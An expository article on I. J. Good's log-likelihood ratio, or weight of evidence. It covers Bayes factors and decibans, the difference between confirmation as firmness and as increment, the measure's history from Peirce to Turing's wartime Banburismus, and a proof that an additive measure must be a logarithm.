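# Good's Log-Likelihood Ratio as a Measure of Confirmation Between Two Hypotheses

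## What does the log-likelihood ratio measure?

The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis against another. To compute it, one divides the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true, then takes the logarithm. A positive value means that the observation supports the first hypothesis, a negative value means that it supports the rival, and zero means that it supports neither. The British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) called this quantity the weight of evidence and argued for it from his 1950 book into his eighties.

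Philosophers discuss the log-likelihood ratio in confirmation theory, the study of how evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. Statisticians know it as the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Both uses rest on a few ideas from elementary probability, and one of Good's examples shows how these ideas fit together.

*Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) gives the example of a hat containing ten fair dice and one loaded die. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and the loaded die one time in three. Someone draws a die at random and throws it. The hypothesis H is that this die is loaded, and the evidence E is the record of the throws.

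### Likelihoods and odds

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true. It can differ greatly from P(B|A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality figures for 2000. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January, about 2.4 million died during the year. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of these died. The probability that a randomly chosen American died, given that they were 75 or older, was 1.36/16.6, or 0.08. The probability that they were 75 or older, given that they died, was 1.36/2.4, or 0.57.

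Statisticians call P(E|H), the probability of an observation E given a hypothesis H, the likelihood of H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the term as unfortunate, and it can mislead, because in ordinary English the likelihood of a hypothesis is its probability. Suppose that ten throws of the die produce four sixes. The likelihood of the hypothesis that the die is loaded is 0.228, the probability that the loaded die gives exactly four sixes in ten throws. The likelihood of the hypothesis that it is fair is 0.054. The two likelihoods add up to about 0.28, so they cannot be the probabilities of the two hypotheses, one of which must be true.

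"The die shows a six one time in three" is a simple hypothesis because it fixes one probability for each possible observation. "The die is loaded somehow" is composite because it covers many possible sets of probabilities, and it has a likelihood only after someone assigns a weight to each kind of loading. Both hypotheses in Good's example are simple, so anyone who accepts the description of the dice will calculate the same likelihoods.

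The last tool is the odds of H, defined as the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, P(H)/P(not-H). A probability of 1/2 corresponds to odds of 1, or "evens", and a probability of 2/3 to odds of 2. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Before any throw, the odds that the die is the loaded one are 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11.

### From Bayes's theorem to Good's rule

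Bayes's theorem follows from writing the probability that H and E are both true in two ways:

P(H|E) × P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

The same holds for the denial of H:

P(not-H|E) × P(E) = P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the observation, which is often hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form of the theorem:

P(H|E)/P(not-H|E) = P(H)/P(not-H) × P(E|H)/P(E|not-H)

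The final odds equal the initial odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing suggested calling this multiplier "the factor in favour of the hypothesis", and Good adopted the name. It is now called the Bayes factor. For simple hypotheses it is the ratio of two likelihoods, but for composite ones each of the two probabilities is an average over the cases that the hypothesis covers.

With the dice, a six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other face has probability 2/3 on the loaded die and 5/6 on the fair one, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5. Separate throws of the same die are independent, so their factors multiply. Four sixes and six other faces give 2⁴ × (4/5)⁶, or about 4.2. The order of the throws makes no difference, because the number of orders in which four sixes can fall among ten throws,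 210, multiplies both likelihoods and cancels.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Good defined the weight of evidence in favour of H provided by E as

W(H:E) = log [P(E|H)/P(E|not-H)]

and the odds form of Bayes's theorem then becomes the rule that Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey from 1985, called the basic property of the measure: "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The colon in W(H:E) stands for "provided by". Good kept it distinct from the upright stroke, which he reserved for whatever one assumes throughout.

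The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. With base 10 it is the ban, and one ban corresponds to a factor of 10. A tenth of a ban is a deciban (db), which Turing (2015) defined as a unit of evidence in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War. A factor's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. A six therefore adds about 3.0 db of evidence for the hypothesis that the die is loaded, and any other face subtracts about 1.0 db. Four sixes in ten throws give a total of +6.2 db.

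The initial odds of 1 to 10 are −10 db. Adding 6.2 db gives final log-odds of −3.8 db, or odds of about 0.42 and a probability of about 0.30. The same calculation for other numbers of sixes gives the following results.

| Sixes in ten throws | Factor for the loaded die | Weight of evidence (db) | Final log-odds (db) | Final probability of loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | −9.7 | −19.7 | 0.01 |
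| 1 | 0.27 | −5.7 | −15.7 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −1.7 | −11.7 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.7 | +2.2 | −7.8 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.2 | +6.2 | −3.8 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 10.5 | +10.2 | +0.2 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 26.2 | +14.2 | +4.2 | 0.72 |

Good worked a more lopsided case, in which the die shows a six eight times in nine throws. The evidence is then worth 23 db, which brings the final log-odds to +13 db, or odds of 20 to 1 that the die is loaded.

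Recent papers still use this vocabulary. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) writes Bayes's theorem for two hypotheses in the same log-odds form and calls the middle term "weight-of-evidence". *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), on testing rival explanations in case studies, describes researchers who score each observation in decibels and then add their prior odds, also in decibels.

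### Firmness and incremental confirmation

Someone who has seen four sixes in ten throws can truthfully say both that the throws support the hypothesis that the die is loaded and that the die is probably fair. These statements are compatible because "confirm" can mean either to support a hypothesis or to make it probable.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word firmness for the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. In this sense, E confirms H when P(H|E) is high, or at least above one half. E incrementally confirms H when it raises the probability of H, even if that probability remains low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a very rare disease. A positive result on a good test makes the disease more probable, but the patient may still be unlikely to have it.

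The weight of evidence measures the increment. Evidence makes H more probable exactly when it raises the odds of H, which happens exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 and W(H:E) is therefore positive. In the table, the evidence begins to favour loading at three sixes, but loading becomes more probable than not only at five. Three or four sixes therefore confirm loading even though it remains improbable. Four sixes also disconfirm the hypothesis that the die is fair, lowering its probability from 0.91 to 0.70, but it is still more probable than loading.

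Good thought that only incremental confirmation should be called confirmation. In a 1968 remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if evidence leaves a hypothesis nearly certain but less probable than before, we should not say that the evidence confirmed it. The same article retells an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes that gives another reason for this view. A father is suspected of abusing his child. A forensic psychiatrist counts a report of abuse by the child as confirming guilt, but also counts the absence of a report as confirming it, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into denial. Both can confirm guilt in the sense of firmness, because guilt could be more probable than not in either case. But they cannot both confirm it incrementally, because the initial probability of guilt is a weighted average of its probability given a report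 and its probability given no report, so those two probabilities cannot both be higher than the initial one.

A single throw of Good's die has the same structure. The odds that the die is fair start at 10 to 1. A six reduces them to 5 to 1, and any other face raises them to 12.5 to 1. Under the firmness reading, both results would "confirm" that the die is fair, so the throw would be useless as a test. The weight of evidence for fairness is negative for a six and positive for any other face.

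Log-odds are a natural scale for firmness, and in Good's rule the weight of evidence is the firmness after the evidence minus the firmness before it. Two people who start with very different opinions about the die will still have different opinions after ten throws, but if they agree on the two likelihoods, they will agree that the throws changed the log-odds by 6.2 db.

The log-likelihood ratio can measure the strength of evidence even when there is no initial opinion about the hypotheses. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, Halpern and Pucella (2014) consider a coin that is either fair or double-headed and lands heads twenty times in a row. Nobody has said how the coin was chosen, so we can't calculate the probability that it is double-headed, but twenty heads are clearly stronger evidence for that hypothesis than one. Each head adds 3.0 db in its favor, and twenty add about 60.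 If we then learn that the coin came from a barrel with a billion fair coins and one double-headed one, the initial log-odds are −90 db and the final log-odds are about −30, or odds of roughly one to a thousand that the coin is double-headed. The coin is therefore almost certainly fair, despite the strong evidence that it is double-headed. Halpern and Pucella chose the log-likelihood ratio as their starting point because most other measures of confirmation require a prior probability for the hypothesis.

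### W(H:E) and W(H/H′:E)

So far we have compared H with its denial. This works for the hat of eleven dice, because a die that is not the loaded one must be fair. In other problems the denial of H often covers many alternatives, and an investigator may want to compare H with just one of them, H′. Good wrote W(H/H′:E) for the weight of evidence in favour of H as compared with H′.

He introduced it as a shorthand. W(H/H′:E) is W(H:E) calculated on the assumption that either H or H′ is true, where the two cannot both be true. Under that assumption, H can be false only if H′ is true, so P(E|not-H) in the denominator becomes P(E|H′). The numerator stays as it was, because H already implies that one of the two is true. The result is

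W(H/H′:E) = W(H:E | H or H′) = log [P(E|H)/P(E|H′)]

Good's rule also has a version for this form, with the ratio P(H)/P(H′) in place of the odds. Adding W(H/H′:E) to the logarithm of that ratio before the evidence gives its logarithm after the evidence. The rule holds even when there are hypotheses other than H and H′.

The two forms give different values if a twelfth die, which shows a six half the time, is added to the hat. If ten throws again produce four sixes, the probability of that result with the new die is 0.205. The comparison between the original loaded die and a fair one stays at +6.2 db, because their likelihoods are unchanged. But the denial of H now covers ten fair dice and one heavily loaded one, and the average probability of the evidence across these eleven is 0.068, so W(H:E) falls to +5.2 db. If half the other dice in the hat were fair and half heavily loaded, it would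 fall to +2.4 db. Unlike W(H/H′:E) between two simple hypotheses, W(H:E) depends on how probable the various alternatives to H are relative to one another.

Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, described weights of evidence as "primarily for discriminating between pairs of hypotheses". He used a criminal trial to illustrate a procedure for handling more than two. The court first weighs guilt against innocence. If guilt comes out well ahead, the court can add another hypothesis, such as that someone has framed the accused, and make a new comparison.

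### The likelihood-ratio significance test

The "likelihood-ratio test" in statistics textbooks has a formula much like Good's, but it is a significance test, used to decide whether data are surprising enough to justify rejecting a chosen "null" hypothesis. It usually compares the highest likelihood that any hypothesis under consideration gives the data with the highest that the null hypothesis allows. Good warned in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* that, outside the simple case, "likelihood ratio" generally means this ratio of maxima, which is not equal to a Bayes factor.

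Suppose the null hypothesis is that the die is fair, and the alternatives are all other probabilities of a six. With four sixes in ten throws, the best-fitting alternative is a die that shows a six 40% of the time, and its likelihood is 4.6 times that of the fair die. Twice the natural logarithm of 4.6 is about 3.1. By the standard approximation, a fair die would produce a value at least this large about 8% of the time, so a statistician working at the conventional 5% level would not reject the null hypothesis.

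This calculation compares the fair die with whichever hypothesis fits the data best, which the statistician identifies only after seeing the data. That hypothesis always fits at least as well as the fair die, so the ratio can count against the fair die but never in its favour. Good's measure compares two hypotheses whose probabilities for every outcome are fixed in advance, and it can favour either one. For example, one six in ten throws favours the fair die by 5.7 db.

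When both hypotheses are simple, the test uses the same ratio as Good, but as a rule for rejecting the null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the most powerful test rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio passes a threshold, which the statistician chooses to limit how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. In ten throws, a fair die produces four or more sixes about 7% of the time and five or more about 1.5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level requires five sixes to reject the hypothesis that the die is fair. Four sixes are too few, although the weight of evidence against the fair die, compared with the loaded die, is then 6.2 db. The two results are compatible because the 5% limit applies to how often the rule errs over many repetitions with a fair die, while the 6.2 db compares how well the two hypotheses predicted these ten throws.

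## Where did the measure come from?

Several people arrived at the measure independently, and Good spent part of his career working out who had come first. In 2003 he found a hint of it in David Hume, who argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. He also thought Laplace had almost stated the idea of a Bayes factor when writing about witnesses in 1820. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added the logarithm and the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878.

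### Peirce's balancing of reasons

Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction*, considered two independent rules for answering yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer 81% of the time and the second 93%. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong, and the odds (Peirce's word was "chance") that both are right are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1.

Peirce then looked for a "thermometer" for belief. It should read zero at an even chance, and two independent arguments together should produce the sum of the beliefs each would produce alone. The logarithm of the chance meets both conditions. In decibans, the two rules are worth 6.3 and 11.2, and their agreement is worth 17.5. He observed that people balance reasons in the same way, by adding up the arguments for a conclusion and subtracting the arguments against it.

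Peirce presented this as the best case for a view he rejected, since he held that a probability is a frequency, not a degree of belief. In his counterexample, someone hides a bean from a large bag under a thimble, then draws other beans one at a time, returning each to the bag. Suppose we count each black bean as an argument that the hidden bean is black, and each white bean as an equal argument against. Twenty black beans in a row then leave the same balance as 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, although the longer record suggests the chance is about even. Peirce concluded that a state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Kasser (2016), in *Two Conceptions of Weight of Evidence*, traces two modern meanings of "weight" to Peirce's article. One is Good's net balance of evidence, and the other is the gross amount of evidence,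 which the economist John Maynard Keynes had in mind.

The beans are not a counterexample to Good's measure, because the draws are not independent arguments about the hidden bean. Each draw also gives information about the mixture in the bag, so the second black bean adds less evidence than the first. Suppose every proportion of black beans is equally probable at the start, an assumption Peirce thought absurd. Then 20 black beans in a row give 13.2 db of evidence for a black hidden bean, and 1,010 black beans in 2,000 draws give less than 0.1 db.

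Good changed his mind about how close Peirce had come to the measure. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credited Peirce with the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Two years later he argued that Peirce had made a mistake and so missed the correct definition. The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that Peirce had made a mistake but thought it was a different one. Levi also pointed out that Peirce opposed Bayesian reasoning and had partly anticipated Neyman and Pearson. Good then revised his view, and in the published discussion of his 1985 survey he described Peirce as having used a special case of weight of evidence.

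Good, commenting on Neyman and Pearson in the same discussion, considers a test that wrongly rejects H with probability α and wrongly accepts it with probability β. Learning only that the test accepted H gives a Bayes factor of (1 − α)/β. For a rule that errs 19% of the time in both directions, this is 81/19, which is Peirce's chance. Peirce's chance equals the final odds only when the initial odds are even. If the answer is yes for one question in eleven, and the rules are equally reliable on both kinds of question, two yes answers give final odds of 5.7 to 1, rather than the 57 to 1 that even initial odds would give.

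### Wrinch, Jeffreys and "support"

The initial odds appear explicitly in a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, the second of their three on probability and scientific inference. According to MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Logic and Scientific Inference*, their view of probability owed much to Keynes and to the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, whose lectures Wrinch had attended. The 1921 paper gives the formula equating the Bayes factor with the ratio of the two probabilities of the evidence, but Good noted that Wrinch and Jeffreys used neither the word "odds" nor the term "Bayes factor".

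In 1936 Jeffreys named the logarithm of this factor "support". He dropped the name three years later in his *Theory of Probability*, where he always took the initial odds to be 1. The weight of evidence therefore equaled the logarithm of the final odds and did not need its own name. Good suspected that Jeffreys wanted rules of inference that would not vary with personal opinion. Good also reported that Jeffreys told a congress in 1970 that statisticians had taken fifty years to appreciate his work with Wrinch, and that he expected philosophers to take another fifty.

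### Turing and Banburismus

Alan Turing worked out the factor in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, without knowing of Peirce's paper. Good, who became his statistical assistant in 1941, told him that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem, and Turing replied, "I suppose so".

Turing needed the factor to attack the Enigma machine of the German navy. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes the problem using documents that the British government later declassified. The machine enciphered each letter with three rotating wheels. The operator chose the wheels from a set of eight and put them in order, which allowed 336 arrangements. The Bombe, an electromechanical device for testing settings, took about 20 minutes for each arrangement, or 112 hours for all of them. Turing's paper-and-pencil method, called Banburismus, could often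 identify the right-hand wheel. That left 42 arrangements, which one Bombe could test in 14 hours.

The method required pairs of messages with parts that the Germans had enciphered with the wheels in the same positions. The codebreakers wrote one message above the other, shifted by some number of places, and asked whether the alignment was right. In a right alignment, both letters in a column have gone through the same substitution, so they match in the cipher exactly when they match in the original German. According to Zabell, this happens about 1 time in 17 in naval messages. In a wrong alignment, the letters match only by coincidence, 1 time in 26.

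These two rates give a score for each column. Let H be the hypothesis that the alignment is right:

- A match has a factor of (1/17)/(1/26), or about 1.53, which is +1.845 db.
- A mismatch has a factor of (16/17)/(25/26), or about 0.979, which is −0.093 db.

A match is therefore modest evidence that the alignment is right, and a mismatch is very weak evidence against it. The total is positive if more than about one column in 21 matches.

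Zabell illustrates how to count matches with the opening words of two English poems. The words appear below in groups of eight letters, with Turing's marks underneath, X for a match and O for a mismatch.

```
IMETATRA VELLERFR OMANANTI QUELANDW
WHENAPRI LWITHITS SHOWERSS WEETTHED
OOXOXOXO OOOOOOOO OOOOOOOO OOXOOOOO
```

If an operator enciphered both lines from the same wheel positions, the letters would change but the pattern of X and O would not. At the naval rates, the 4 matches and 28 mismatches score 4 × 1.845 − 28 × 0.093, or +4.8 db, a factor of 3 in favour of the alignment.

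Evidence of 4.8 db is far from enough to show that an alignment is right. For a typical pair of messages, the codebreakers had to try 50 alignments. If exactly one is right and all are equally probable at the start, the odds on each are 1 to 49, or −16.9 db. Adding 4.8 db gives −12.1 db, or odds of about 1 to 16.

Longer overlaps would help, but Enigma messages had at most 200 letters. A right alignment of 200 columns contains about 12 matches on average, which, with 188 mismatches, score only +4.7 db. Turing therefore also scored runs of consecutive matches. Two messages may contain the same word, such as "convoy", in the same place, so long runs occur in right alignments much more often than the match rate for single letters would suggest. In wrong alignments, three given consecutive columns all match with a probability of only 1 in 17,576. Turing proposed estimating how often each kind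 of run occurs in right alignments by comparing samples of ordinary language.

The codebreakers then used the correct alignments to identify the right-hand wheel. Each wheel pushes its left-hand neighbour forward one step at a certain point in its rotation, called the turnover point, and the German designers had given the five original wheels different turnover points. If two messages began with the other two wheels in the same positions, the correct alignment showed whether the right-hand wheel had passed its turnover point between its two starting positions. With enough pairs of messages, the codebreakers could locate that point and so tell which wheel it was. They used Banburismus for about two years and stopped in September 1943, when more powerful Bombes made the shortcut unnecessary.

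### Bans and decibans

The ban is named after Banbury, the town where a printer produced the tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. Turing formed "deciban" by analogy with the decibel. When he used natural logarithms, he called the unit a natural ban.

Good arrived at Bletchley in May 1941 and found entries such as 3.6, meaning 3.6 db. He first suggested leaving out the decimal point, then proposed rounding each score to the nearest half-deciban and recording the number of half-decibans, so that 3.6 db became 7. Before recommending the change, he calculated that the rounding would lose little evidence. Most scores were now single digits, which were easier to add, and according to Zabell the change halved the time that Banburismus took.

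Turing used half-decibans for other ciphers too. In one of his examples, the cipher moves each letter along the alphabet by the sum of three digits. Middling sums are more common than extreme ones, so a guess at the original text becomes more credible if it requires middling shifts. Turing enciphered the word "ambassador" this way and scored the correct guess at 15 half-decibans, which changes odds of 2 to 1 against into nearly 3 to 1 in favor.

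Good thought that a deciban was also a natural unit for human judgment. In his survey he called it about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive, just as a decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness a person can hear. He had earlier put the threshold at "a deciban or half-deciban". He hoped the unit would eventually improve the judgments of doctors and lawyers. The comparison with hearing is only an analogy. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.56 but raises 0.99 only to 0.992. A careful person might notice the first change, but the claim holds across the whole scale only if people are equally sensitive to the second.

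### Good's book and the years of secrecy

Good wrote the first draft of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946, and Turing read it. Cambridge University Press rejected the book, and another publisher brought it out in 1950. In the preface, Good named Jeffreys and the philosopher F. P. Ramsey among his main influences. One chapter deals with weighing evidence, but Good could not mention Banbury. He wrote instead that Turing had suggested borrowing the notation of bels and decibels from acoustics.

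Good returned to weight of evidence in dozens of later papers. Some extended wartime results, including Turing's theorems on how the measure behaves on average. These papers acknowledged Turing but did not hint at the results' origin. The secrecy also left Good unable to defend his methods. Zabell recalls a 1971 conference at which an audience member attacked Bayesian methods as lacking practical use. Good was not free to say that he had used them daily against Enigma.

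In a 1976 lecture on Bletchley's computers, Good first disclosed that he had worked there, but he left out the codebreaking methods. In his 1979 paper, he attributed the factor, the deciban and several theorems to Turing. He also mentioned "an important classified process called Banburismus" without explaining it. The British government released Turing's own account of the factor and the deciban only in 2012, about seventy years after he wrote it.

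### Rediscoveries and a close relative

Others reached the same definition. Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, defined weight of evidence as the logarithm of the Bayes factor in a 1961 paper on learning in random networks. Good noted that they arrived at both the definition and the name independently of his book. Myron Tribus, also independently, called the quantity "evidence" in 1969.

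The philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim came close in 1952. They began with conditions that a measure of "factual support" should satisfy and derived the formula

F = [P(E|H) − P(E|not-H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|not-H)]

This depends only on the likelihood ratio. Dividing the top and bottom by P(E|not-H), and writing the ratio as e^W, where W is the weight of evidence in natural logarithms, gives

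F = (e^W − 1)/(e^W + 1)

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(−W/2) then gives

F = (e^(W/2) − e^(−W/2))/(e^(W/2) + e^(−W/2)) = tanh(W/2)

Good's survey appears to print sinh here, which must be an error, because sinh grows without limit while F always lies between −1 and 1.

F rises whenever W rises, so the two measures give the same ranking of evidence by strength, but on different scales. In Good's loaded-die example, four sixes in ten throws have a factor of 4.2 and give F = 0.61. A second set of ten throws with the same result doubles the weight of evidence from 6.2 to 12.4 db, but raises F only to 0.89.

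### Good's quarrel with "degree of confirmation"

Kemeny and Oppenheim's "support" and Good's "weight of evidence" both refer to what the evidence contributes. Carnap used "degree of confirmation" for firmness, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. After four sixes in ten throws, the hypothesis that the die is fair would have a degree of confirmation of 0.70, although the throws count against it. Good called this usage a mistake that had led philosophers into "a quagmire of confusion". He also argued that "weight of evidence" was more flexible, because we can naturally say that the weight of evidence is against a hypothesis, but not that the degree of confirmation is.

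Karl Popper argued that the degree to which evidence corroborates a hypothesis cannot be a probability, and in 1959 he called this one of the most interesting findings of the philosophy of knowledge. Good replied that a dozen British codebreakers had taken it for granted eighteen years earlier. They called the degree of corroboration the "score" or "decibannage".

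## Why take the logarithm, and what does the sign mean?

The codebreakers at Bletchley could have reached the same odds by multiplying factors instead of adding decibans. But the raw likelihood ratio is awkward to read, because evidence for H can give any value above 1, while equally strong evidence for the rival H′ gives a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car drove away from an accident, and it was either green (H) or blue (H′). Ann saw it in poor light, in which she gets the colour right 80% of the time, whichever of the two it is. If she reports green, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If she reports blue, it is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The two reports are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, yet 4 is three units above the neutral value of 1, while 1/4 is only three quarters of a unit below it. The average of 4 and 1/4 is about 2.1, which looks like evidence for green, although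 two such reports from separate witnesses would cancel exactly.

In decibans (db), the reports are worth +6.0 and −6.0, which average to zero. The conversion is easy to do mentally because, as Good pointed out, factors of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are close to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 db.

### The sign

A logarithm rises as its argument rises, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The ratio P(E|H)/P(E|H′) exceeds 1 exactly when its top exceeds its bottom. It follows that W(H/H′:E) is

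- positive when P(E|H) is greater than P(E|H′),
- zero when the two are equal, and
- negative when P(E|H) is less than P(E|H′).

In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson (2002) compare several measures of support, all of which are positive for confirmation, negative for disconfirmation and zero for irrelevance. The sign of W has the same meaning when H′ is the denial of H. If H′ is instead one of several rivals, a positive sign means only that E favours H over H′, and E may have made both less probable and a third hypothesis more probable.

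The sign depends on which likelihood is larger, not on whether either is large. If E has a probability of 1 in 10,000 given H and 1 in 100,000 given H′, the weight is +10 db, even though E would be surprising in either case. Detailed evidence is usually improbable under both hypotheses. Good thought that in a legal case the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis was often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

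Swapping the hypotheses turns the ratio upside down, and the logarithm of 1/x is −log x, so

W(H′/H:E) = −W(H/H′:E)

Ann's report of green is worth +6.0 db for green against blue and −6.0 db for blue against green, so the choice of which hypothesis to put in the numerator changes only the sign. Values from successive comparisons can also be added. Suppose the car could also have been turquoise, and Ann calls turquoise cars green 40% of the time. Her report then favours green over turquoise by 3.0 db and turquoise over blue by 3.0 db. These add up to the 6.0 db by which it favours green over blue, because the likelihood of turquoise cancels when the two ratios are multiplied.

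Replacing the evidence E by its denial reverses the sign of the weight and usually changes its size. The sign reverses because if E is more probable given H than given H′, then the absence of E is less probable given H than given H′. In Banburismus a match between two letters counted about twenty times as much as a mismatch. Ann's two possible reports have equal and opposite weights only because she is equally reliable about both colours.

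### Adding weights

Good compared weights of evidence to the weights in the scales of the Goddess of Justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other. The comparison requires that weights add. To see that they do, write the probability of two pieces of evidence, E and F, in steps:

P(E and F|H) = P(E|H) × P(F|H and E)

P(E and F|H′) = P(E|H′) × P(F|H′ and E)

Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives a sum. If H′ is the denial of H, the result is

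W(H:E and F) = W(H:E) + W(H:F given E)

This holds however E and F are related, provided the probabilities exist, and it extends to any number of observations. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, write the total for a stream of data as a sum with one term per observation. Each term compares the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses, given all the earlier observations.

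The formula becomes simpler if E and F are conditionally independent, which means that once we fix which hypothesis is true, learning E does not change the probability of F. Then P(F|H and E) is just P(F|H), the same goes for H′, and

W(H:E and F) = W(H:E) + W(H:F)

Suppose that Ben, who is as reliable as Ann, saw the car from another street and also reports green. The two reports are not independent in the everyday sense. If green and blue were equally probable at the start, Ann's report raises the probability that Ben will report green from 50% to 68%, because it makes it more probable that the car was green. But if the car's colour is known, her report does not change the probability of his. The two weights therefore add to 12.0 db, which turns even odds into odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, that the car was green.

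Now suppose that Ben saw nothing and repeats whatever Ann says. His report alone is still worth +6.0 db, because he reports green in 80% of cases with a green car and 20% of cases with a blue one. But once Ann has reported green, Ben is certain to do so whatever the colour of the car, so the factor for his report is 1/1 and its weight is zero. The total is 6.0 db and the probability of green is 0.80. Adding the two separate weights gives 12.0 db and a probability of 0.94, which is wrong because it uses W(H:F) where the formula requires W(H:F given E).

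Good stated the general principle that evidence has zero weight the second time it is used. He applied it to jurors who treat the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt. The evidence at the trial overlaps with the reasons for putting him on trial, so these jurors count some of the evidence twice.

Partial copying falls in between. Suppose Ben repeats Ann half the time and otherwise reports what he saw. After Ann reports green, Ben also reports green with probability 0.9 if the car was green and 0.6 if it was blue. His agreement adds only 1.8 db, but his disagreement would still contribute the full −6.0 db, because a witness who contradicts Ann cannot have copied her.

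Dependence can also make the total weight larger than the sum of the parts. Two students give the same wrong answer, which 10% of students choose, and the question is whether one copied from the other. Either answer alone has probability 0.1 under both hypotheses, so its weight is zero. Both answers together have probability 0.1 if there was copying and 0.01 if there was not, which gives a weight of +10 db in favor of copying.

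Philosophers who study reasons for belief have found the same problem. *Nair on adding up reasons* measures the strength of a reason by the log-likelihood ratio and describes cases in which two reasons together are no stronger than either one alone, or even weaker. In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb gives axioms under which strengths add, but only for reasons that do not overlap.

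Conditional independence can fail even when no one has copied anyone else. Herman Rubin pointed out to Good that the condition usually requires both hypotheses to be simple. The hat with twelve dice holds the original loaded die, ten fair dice and a more heavily loaded one. If H is the hypothesis that the die drawn is the original loaded one, a first six gives 2.3 db for H against its denial, but a second six adds only 1.4 db. The throws of any given die are independent, but the first six makes the more heavily loaded die more probable relative to the fair ones, so a second six is less surprising if H is false.

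### Why it has to be a logarithm

Other functions also rise with the likelihood ratio, but none of them turns multiplication into addition. Let f be a rule that gives a score to every positive ratio. Suppose that f preserves order, so that a larger ratio gets a larger score, and that

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

for all positive x and y. The proof that f is a logarithm takes four steps.

1. Setting x and y to 1 gives f(1) = f(1) + f(1), so f(1) = 0.
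2. Multiplying x by itself n times gives f(xⁿ) = n f(x). In the same way, the nth root of x must score f(x)/n. Since x times 1/x is 1, f(1/x) must be −f(x).
3. Write k for f(10). By the second step, f(10^q) = kq for every fraction q, positive or negative.
4. Any positive x equals 10^t, where t is the base-10 logarithm of x. If t is not a fraction, choose a fraction q just below it and a fraction r just above it. Because f preserves order, f(x) lies between kq and kr. As q and r close in on t, the only value left for f(x) is kt.

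So f(x) = k log₁₀ x, and k is positive because f(10) must exceed f(1). The proof does not require f to be continuous, although continuity could replace the appeal to order in the last step. The first two steps also show that the neutral point of zero and the reversal of sign follow from additivity alone.

Only k remains free, and it sets the unit. The weights are in bans if k is 1 and in decibans if k is 10. Setting k to 2.303 gives natural logarithms, and setting it to 3.322 gives logarithms to base 2, whose unit is the bit. One bit is 3.01 decibans. Changing the base multiplies every weight by the same positive number, like converting lengths from metres to feet, so it cannot change a weight's sign or the ratio between two weights.

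The proof requires f to be defined for every positive ratio. If the only possible ratios were 1, 2, 3 and 6, the scores 0, 1, 5 and 6 would preserve their order and turn 2 × 3 = 6, the only product in the set that doesn't involve multiplying by 1, into a sum. But no logarithm gives 3 a score five times that of 2.

Additivity can also be derived from weaker assumptions. Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (written in 1988), assumes only that some continuous rule combines the effects of two pieces of evidence, and that strengthening either effect strengthens the combination. Evidence can be grouped in any way, so combining E and F first and then combining the result with G must give the same answer as combining E with F and G together. A theorem by the mathematician János Aczél then implies that the rule is addition on some scale. Multiplying likelihood ratios is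 a rule of this kind, and taking logarithms turns it into addition.

### Infinite and undefined weights

If E is possible given H but impossible given H′, the ratio's denominator is zero, the weight is plus infinity, and E refutes H′. In the opposite case, the weight is minus infinity and E refutes H. For example, a single tail refutes the hypothesis that a coin is double-headed, however many heads came before it.

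Assigning a likelihood of zero is a strong commitment because it can produce an infinite weight of evidence, which no finite weight can cancel. If we assume that Ann never calls a blue car green, her report of green proves that the car was not blue, whatever a hundred other witnesses report. If we allow her one such error in a million, her report has a large weight of 59 db, but contrary evidence can outweigh it.

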